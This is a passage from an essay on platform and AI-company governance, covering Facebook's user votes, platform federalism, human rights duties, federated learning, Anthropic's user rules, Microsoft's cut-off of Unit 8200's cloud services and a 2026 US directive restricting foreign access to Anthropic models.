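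Facebook blamed apathy for the last result. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012), a Facebook vice-president, wrote that the company had publicised the vote by email and in news feeds, yet fewer than one per cent of users took part. Critics blamed the design, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote* called the June vote a farce, reporting that before the vote Facebook notified only the two million or so users who had "liked" its governance page. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from around the December vote and found many complaints about poor notice, including from users who had found Facebook's email in a spam folder after voting closed. But people who comment on a governance page are unusually interested in governance, so their complaints don't show that better notice would have brought out hundreds of millions of voters, and it probably wouldn't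 have.

These were referendums, and a user organisation wouldn't need 300 million people. The 668,872 who voted in December were more than three times the number of workers the postal union represents. But if so few users chose the representatives of a billion, a small, determined group could take over. Garden also sees this danger.

The December vote supports Shadmy on a different point. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reported that the new terms removed the voting clause. Users' right to vote existed only in Facebook's terms, so Facebook could abolish it by amending them, against the wishes of most who voted, which it could not have done to a right created by legislation.

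### Platform federalism

Monteiro (2026), in *Platform Federalism*, also wants to build collective user power, but doubts that bargaining over policies is enough. Much of a platform's authority lies in judging how a policy applies to a particular post, and new events may require changes faster than negotiators can agree on them. He therefore proposes that users do some of the governing themselves.

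Shadmy's model divides authority as a federal state does. User communities, such as Reddit's forums or Facebook's groups, would have primary control over what members may post, how posts are ranked and how the interface works. The platform would keep specified powers, such as removing child sexual abuse material and detecting coordinated manipulation, and could step in when a community broke the shared rules. Users would draw up their demands in citizens' assemblies and bargain with the company over a "compact" that sets the boundary between the community's powers and the platform's. If the company overstepped that boundary, for example by taking over a protesting forum, as Reddit did, the community would have a remedy.

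Monteiro would address the problem of strikes by letting a whole community move to another platform with its data, so that nobody has to leave alone. To give companies an incentive to accept this arrangement, Congress could make section 230's immunity conditional on it. Garden concedes that a law on platform unions isn't politically feasible today and would face serious First Amendment objections. Shadmy's proposal would face much the same obstacles in the United States.

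Noa would gain from federalism only if she had posted her picture in a group, because the basic model doesn't cover personal profiles. A group that monitors the police would probably leave the picture up, but a neighbourhood group run by the officer's friend might remove it faster than before. Monteiro admits that volunteer moderators can be arbitrary or corrupt. Shadmy's organisation would cover every user but leave the final decision to Facebook, while Monteiro's communities could make some decisions themselves, with the drawback of creating many small rulers. He shares her caution about legitimacy, and avoids the word "constitution" because a platform's users are not "the people".

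### Human rights duties for companies

Another approach would bind companies to the rights that already bind states. In *Digital Rights and the Outer Limits of International Human Rights Law*, Shany (2023), Shadmy's co-author on the Israeli takedown case, treats direct duties for platforms as part of a third "generation" of digital rights, which departs from the traditional focus on governments. In *Big Tech Companies’ Obligations under International Human Rights Law*, Shany (2025) assesses three attempts to impose such duties and is fairly pessimistic about the progress so far.

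The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on companies to respect human rights but don't bind them. States have been negotiating a treaty to strengthen the principles, and the 2023 draft would require them to make companies liable in domestic law. Shany points out that victims would still depend on the state and have no direct route to an international body.

Meta made the second attempt itself, by adopting a human rights policy and setting up the Oversight Board, which applies human rights law in nearly all its decisions. Shany finds this model "interesting and promising". But Meta decides what the Board may review and could stop funding it, and no other large technology company has created anything similar.

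The third attempt comes from independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. The expert on free expression has published standards for technology companies and written to them about alleged abuses, including at least 14 letters on individual complaints by 2023. Companies have replied sporadically. Shany thinks the experts can give useful guidance, but that their work is a limited basis for controlling companies. He ends by asking whether human rights law is the right framework for big technology companies.

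In one case, the Board said it was particularly concerned about Facebook removing posts on public matters in countries that protect free expression poorly. Shany sees this as a reversal of roles, with a company expected to correct the failings of states. Users in those countries may welcome the help, but a company that decides where the state has failed, and what to do about it, comes close to shaping the public good by itself, which Shadmy wanted to avoid.

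### Design, investment and the Digital Services Act

According to her profile at the Three Generations project, Shadmy currently studies ways to protect digital rights other than human rights law, including design, investment, corporate governance and ethical mechanisms, and the drawbacks of relying on them. Encryption is an example of design, though not one the profile gives. If a platform can't read Noa's messages, they stay private whether or not she has a legal right to privacy. An investor could also make funding conditional on encryption. Such measures can work without collective action by users, but the company could later remove the encryption, much as it could remove Noa's audience menu. Corporate governance connects this research to the earlier proposal, since a voice in the company's decisions could help users keep such protections.

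Shany cites the European Union's recent laws as evidence that states can regulate large platforms if they cooperate. One of them, the Digital Services Act, lets Noa authorise a non-profit organisation to exercise her rights to reasons and appeals. But the organisation would act for her as an individual, usually after Facebook had removed her picture. The Act gives no organisation a right to bargain over the community standards before they take effect. Monteiro makes a broader version of this complaint, that such laws regulate how platforms govern but neglect the question of who should govern. If Facebook widened its rule on violence, it would have to tell its users in Berlin, but unless they brought a legal challenge, they could refuse the new rule only by leaving.

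## AI companies, cloud providers and digital sovereignty

Facebook deals with Noa as one user among billions. AI companies and cloud providers also sell to governments and armies. The legal arrangement is much the same, with the company owning the servers and the customer accepting its terms, so the company's rules can bind a state as well as a citizen.

Shadmy has published little on this. According to a University of Haifa conference page, her central research question is how new technologies challenge or change modern legal and political institutions, and that includes AI. But her main paper on the subject dates from March 2024, before the disputes described here, and she doesn't seem to have commented on them publicly.

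### Decentralised AI

In that paper, *Reimagining Decentralized AI*, Shadmy and Ligett (2024) go back to the hopes that researchers had when they first proposed decentralised machine learning, and use them to judge the field as it now stands. The best-known technique is federated learning, which Google researchers proposed in 2016 and the company then used to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard. It works in rounds:

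1. A server sends the current model to many phones.
2. Each phone trains the model a little further on the messages stored there.
3. The phones send back the changes to the model and keep the messages.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to phones with more data, and starts again.

Shadmy and Ligett examine what such designs can and can't do for the privacy and human agency of end users, and for companies and civic bodies in competition and collaboration. They then set out the legal and technical developments that decentralised systems would need to realise "their liberating potential".

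The four steps suggest why technology alone wouldn't be enough. Noa's messages stay on her phone, which helps her privacy, although researchers have sometimes managed to reconstruct training data from the changes that devices send back. But whoever runs the server still decides what the model learns to do, who may take part and who can use the result. Noa would have no more say over the model than she had over Facebook's community standards. A law could give her one, for instance by letting the people who contribute data vote on what the model is for. (That example isn't from the paper.)

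The cost of computing is another obstacle. *Federated Learning is a Lens towards a Democratized Future*, a position paper, accepts that the demand for computing power concentrates AI development in larger companies, but argues that federated learning can still inspire a more cooperative and accountable alternative. That may be true for small models, but the largest ones need data centres full of specialised chips, and phones are unlikely to replace those soon, however many are used.

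### Three layers in an AI company

Shadmy's three layers of norms describe online platforms. An AI company has a rough counterpart to each, though she doesn't appear to have made this comparison herself. Suppose that Noa, before posting her picture, asks a chatbot to name the police officer and suggest a caption.

The usage policy, which corresponds to Facebook's terms of service, might forbid customers to use the chatbot to expose or harass people. The interface lets Noa upload the picture and rate the answer, but has no button for disputing a refusal. The third layer is the model's behaviour. Its developers trained it to avoid identifying strangers from their faces and to choose mild wording, so it declines to name the officer and suggests "A difficult moment at today's demonstration".

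Noa will notice the refusal, but she may not realise that the bland caption also reflects a norm. When Facebook deletes a post, she at least knows what she wrote, whereas here the company's preferences shape the text as it is generated. In other respects this layer is weaker than Facebook's classifier, because engineers can't adjust a model's behaviour as exactly as a classifier's threshold, and Noa can often get a sharper caption by rewording her request.

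"Big Tech's War on Democracy," an opinion piece in *Compact*, draws on Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that software regulates people through its design. It also notes that technology companies borrow the language of government, citing Anthropic's "Constitution" for its Claude models. The borrowing is loose in this case, because a state's constitution mainly limits the government, whereas Anthropic's mainly sets out how Claude should behave.

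Anthropic also makes rules for its users. On 8 October 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the ban covers only extreme cases, and does not apply to ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research.

Anthropic wrote this rule and enforces it, partly through its models. Since August 2025 it has let some of them end a conversation when a user persists in abuse, though the user can immediately start another. Anthropic can also suspend an account. The user can appeal through an online form, but the appeal goes to Anthropic, not to a separate body like Meta's Oversight Board. The European Union's Digital Services Act may not help the user much either, because its duties on complaints and out-of-court dispute settlement apply to platforms that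 spread users' posts to the public, and a conversation with a chatbot is private.

Shadmy complained that Facebook gave users rights without accepting any duties. Anthropic's ban does almost the reverse. It gives users a duty without settling whether anyone holds the corresponding right, because Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Legally, users owe the duty to Anthropic, which can waive it, as it has for research. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and a company that agrees with him might see no reason for such a rule. Each company acts on its own view of whether AIs have moral status, and its users have to accept that view.

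But they can change companies more easily than they can leave Facebook. Noa doesn't use the chatbot to reach her friends, so she loses little by switching to a competitor. She could also download a model and run it on her own computer, where no company can suspend her. A chatbot's refusal to write Noa's caption also affects other people less, because she can write it herself and they can still read it.

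The chatbot's words are also the company's own product, so some of the company's restrictions look more like editing than governing. Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company from liability for text its own model wrote, so Kohl's explanation of platform power through legal immunity may not apply to chatbots. Shadmy's worry about the public sphere still has some force if millions of people use the same few models to phrase their opinions. But showing that an AI company shapes public debate as Facebook does would require evidence of how much people rely on those models.

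### What digital sovereignty means

The comparison with a ruler is more convincing when a customer can't easily leave, and this can be true of a state that has built its systems on a company's cloud. Lorber (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty*, a paper for the Institute for National Security Studies, defines the term as a state's ability to control its digital infrastructure, data, core technologies and the rules that govern them, with as little dependence on outsiders as possible. She describes three stages:

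- A user state buys technology and services from abroad, which is efficient but leaves it dependent.
- An owner state has its own data centres and sets its own security standards.
- A producer state makes the core technologies too, "from chip to algorithm".

Lorber places Israel between the first two stages. It has a strong technology industry, but multinational companies largely control its cloud infrastructure, AI services and data centres. Israel doesn't classify any of these as critical national infrastructure. She recommends that it do so and combine government, private and global clouds under Israeli law.

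Digital sovereignty concerns the power of the state, whereas Shadmy is concerned with the people under a platform's rules. A state can gain digital sovereignty without giving those people more say. Israel, for example, could own every server in the country, and Noa would still have no more say over what prosecutors ask Facebook to remove.

One risk Lorber lists is that Israel could lose access to critical services in a crisis. Five months before her paper appeared, Microsoft cut off some of the services an Israeli intelligence unit was using.

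### Microsoft and Unit 8200

From 2022, Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, reportedly used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) recounts the investigation by the Guardian and the Israeli magazine +972 that exposed the programme in August 2025. Intelligence sources told the journalists that the unit had lacked the infrastructure to hold a whole population's calls. The programme was reportedly meant to allow analysis of millions of calls a day. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

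Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it believed it had kept to its human rights commitments. After the August report, it opened a second inquiry. It also said that its standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, and that the company was disabling certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said the inquiry had relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company doesn't read its customers' content in such cases. Microsoft therefore enforced its rule without examining the calls, and probably wouldn't have acted without the journalists' reporting.

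Shadmy's account of where platforms get their authority closely fits this case. Microsoft could act against an army without any public power because it owned the servers and had terms governing their use. But the army was treated better than Noa. Executives explained the decision to Israeli officials, and Microsoft cut off particular services while continuing its other work for the country.

Unlike Noa, a state can also bargain over the terms. In October 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that Israel's Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon forbids the two companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. If the report is right, Israel used a contract to deny Google and Amazon the power to suspend service that contract law gave Microsoft.

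Berger, a doctoral researcher at Stanford who once worked for Israel's Deputy State Attorney, sees Microsoft as a "surveillance intermediary". Alan Rozenshtein introduced this term in 2018 for companies that stand between a government and the people it wants to watch. Apple acted as one when it refused to unlock the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone for the FBI. The government wanted data from a device Apple had made, whereas Microsoft was supplying the infrastructure for the surveillance, so it could stop its part in the programme by withdrawing the service.

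Berger thinks such restraint can be valuable because few others are likely to provide it. Unit 8200 failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which gives it a strong incentive to collect as much as it can. Other government agencies are unlikely to second-guess it, and courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security. The Israeli High Court's ruling in *Adalah* gives this some support.

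But Berger also takes the danger to national security seriously. A company that holds an agency's sensitive data could end the contract without notice, and might stop a programme that is lawful and justified. If such terminations become common, security agencies may avoid foreign suppliers altogether. It's also unclear how far the principle extends. Microsoft objected to the use of Azure for mass surveillance, but an analyst could write up the intercepted calls in Word on a computer running Windows. Berger wants companies to publish clear policies in advance, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether their government should have a say in such decisions.

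The cut-off may not have made a practical difference, though both views assume it did. Israeli military officials told reporters that the unit had expected it and backed up the data, and that the cut-off did not damage the army's operational capabilities. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but if they were right, Microsoft mainly ended its own involvement, without endangering Israel or doing much to protect Palestinians from surveillance.

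The Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded had no part in this. They had no contract with Microsoft for the service, and most of them can't vote in Israel. Shadmy's user organisations wouldn't have helped them either, because the user was the unit itself.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government did to Anthropic roughly what Microsoft had done to Unit 8200. *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* (Lorber, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June that told the company to end all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic had very little time to comply and faced civil and criminal penalties if it didn't.

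The directive targeted foreigners, but Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. The government later let a few operators of critical infrastructure in the United States use Mythos 5. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

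The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which let it restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. No federal statute expressly authorises the government to block access to an AI model, and Lorber reports that legal experts consider the basis for doing so unclear. A presidential order from the same month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

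Days after the directive to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but stressed that the arrangement was temporary. This resembles the Israeli voluntary track, in which platforms also face a state that could regulate them. OpenAI had a stronger reason to comply than Facebook did, because it had just seen the government act against a competitor.

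Lorber concludes from the episode that states must now worry about "access sovereignty", the ability to count on continued use of the most advanced models. Even a close ally such as Israel could lose access through a decision in Washington. She doesn't think Israel can or should become fully independent, and advises it to negotiate for preferred access, invest in domestic computing and keep the ability to run advanced models locally. Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, puts more weight on self-reliance, arguing in *The Jerusalem Post*'s "Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns" that the country needs its own AI capabilities and data centres to stay independent.

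### Who could overrule whom

Israel had no quick way to overrule Microsoft. The company is American and the servers were in the Netherlands, so an Israeli court order would have been hard to enforce abroad. Israel could have sued for breach of contract or put pressure on Microsoft's large business in the country, but neither would have restored the service that week. The American and Dutch governments had more direct legal power over the arrangement than Israel did, even though Israel's army was using the service.

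Anthropic was in a weaker position than Israel. The company could have challenged the directive in court, perhaps with some success given the doubtful legal basis, but it would have risked prosecution by keeping the models available in the meantime. Its foreign customers could do even less, because their contracts were with Anthropic and a contract doesn't oblige a company to break its own country's law. An organisation of Anthropic's users couldn't have voted the directive down either.

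Shadmy's quasi-sovereign companies therefore come closer to sovereignty in relation to some governments than others. Microsoft could act almost as a sovereign towards Israel, but the US government could stop an American company from serving the rest of the world. The June directive is only limited evidence against Kohl's doubt that governments could supervise cyberspace in practice, because switching off two products is far easier than checking billions of posts.

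The directive also complicates an argument by Cohen (2025), a law professor at Georgetown, that the power of "tech oligarchs" is designed to be largely immune to the traditional tools of economic regulation. It doesn't contradict her directly, because export controls exist to protect national security. But it shows that a government with few effective economic tools may still have national security tools, at least against companies based in its territory. Most governments can't use such tools against the American companies they depend on.

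They can reduce that dependence by running models and storing data on their own machines. An Israeli hospital with its own copy of a model could keep using it whatever Anthropic or the US government decided. If Unit 8200 had used its own machines, it would not have been bound by Microsoft's terms of service. The Palestinians whose calls it stored would then have had to rely on Israeli agencies and courts, which Berger doubts would restrain the unit.
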